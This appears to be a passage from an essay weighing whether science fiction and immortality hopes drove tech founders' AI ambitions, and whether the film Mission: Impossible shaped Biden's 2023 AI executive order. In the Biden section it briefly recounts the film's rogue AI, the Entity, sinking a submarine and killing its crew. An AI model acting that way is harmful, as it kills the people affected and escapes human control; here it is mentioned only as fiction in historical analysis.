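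Aeon's *Silicon Valley has a science fiction problem* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk told the US Secretary of War and senior Pentagon leaders, "We want to make Star Trek real". Their department buys rocket launches, and *Star Trek* is a good way to make a space programme sound exciting. The speech shows that Musk finds the series useful for describing his goals, but it doesn't show that he took his politics from science fiction. He may well have got some of his goals from it, given the decades he has spent on rockets.

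Noah Smith, an economics blogger, disputes the political part of the argument in his Noahpinion post *In defense of science fiction*. He writes that science fiction is politically very varied, with writers as different as Ursula K. Le Guin and Robert Heinlein, and that billionaires who come away from it thinking billionaires are good probably wanted to hear that already. Surveys of viewers have the same problem, since viewers may have held their views before watching. Stross could answer that a twelve-year-old boy reads whatever the library has, before he is a billionaire who wants approval. Neither has evidence that would settle the question, such as a record of what the founders believed before they started reading.

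Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever* (2025) puts more weight on what the founders hope for. According to Hachette's summary of the book (2025), Musk, Bezos, Altman and others see only one good future, with trillions of people living in space, "functionally immortal" and served by superintelligent AIs. Becker considers these visions wildly implausible and often immoral. They are also old. The book's reviewer at net.wars (2025) had a friend who would now be 93 and who first read about living long enough to live forever at about age eight. That would have been around 1940, before Lewis wrote *That Hideous Strength*.

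One detail in OpenAI's account of the 2017 negotiation supports Becker. According to OpenAI, Musk told the others on a call that he didn't care about shares for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. If so, his dream of settling space directly affected how much of an AI company he wanted to own. But OpenAI is his opponent in court, and Musk might have given Mars as his reason for wanting a majority stake because it sounded nobler than money.

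Other people in the industry were motivated by money or curiosity, neither of which requires a belief in living forever. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in their email that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions, and that this was why they hadn't objected sooner to Musk's demand for control. Geoffrey Hinton, asked why he did AI research if he expected governments to use it to terrorise people, said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

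Hassabis says he wants to cure diseases, and he has acted accordingly. DeepMind's system was already the world's best at predicting protein shapes when the head of the project wanted to move on. Mallaby says Hassabis replaced him and continued the work because he wanted predictions accurate enough to help design medicines. The work later won a Nobel Prize. Becker's supporters could reply that curing every disease is not so different from abolishing death. But wanting cures for patients in general is unlike Filostrato's plan to decide who would live.

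The hope of immortality doesn't by itself explain much of what people do about AI either, since it can lead one person to found an AI company and another to campaign against all such companies. Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, notes that Becker's book opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality. Yudkowsky is also the best-known opponent of building a superintelligence with current methods.

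Having read science fiction is even weaker evidence of a motive. Suppose that 90 out of 100 AI engineers read it as teenagers, and that 10 of the 100 want to rule other people. If those 10 were as likely as the rest to have read it, 9 of them did. The chance that a reader wants to rule is then 9 in 90, or 10 percent, the same as for any engineer in the group. To show that the books matter, Stross and Becker would need evidence that founders who seek power read more science fiction than colleagues who don't, or read it differently.

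### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

The best-known example of an official watching such a story is President Biden. According to *Biden signing new AI order* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023), an Associated Press report, he spent part of a weekend at Camp David watching *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI called the Entity sinks a submarine and kills its crew. The report's source was Bruce Reed, the deputy White House chief of staff, who watched the film with him. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

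Reed's remark implies that Biden was worried before the film began. Two days later, Fortune (2023) quoted the remark but wrote that the film had "helped inspire" Biden's executive order on AI, which is more than Reed said.

Biden had sources of information about AI besides the film. According to the Associated Press text carried by SHOOTonline, the order followed months of meetings. His science advisers discussed AI at two of their meetings, and his Cabinet discussed it at two. He had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software turn three seconds of someone's voice into a fake conversation. Scientists had also told him about benefits, such as better models of extreme floods.

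Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It required the developers of the most powerful AI systems to share their safety test results with the government (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024, *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*). It also called for guidance on labelling AI-made content, which has more to do with fake images and cloned voices than with the film's Entity. The safety tests are closer to the film's subject, but researchers and companies had already been discussing them for months.

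The film plausibly influenced Biden, but probably only a little. Reed, a first-hand witness, described Biden's mood but named no decision that changed because of the film. As with the 2014 article by Hawking and his colleagues, the film gave people who were already worried about AI a vivid example to mention. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.
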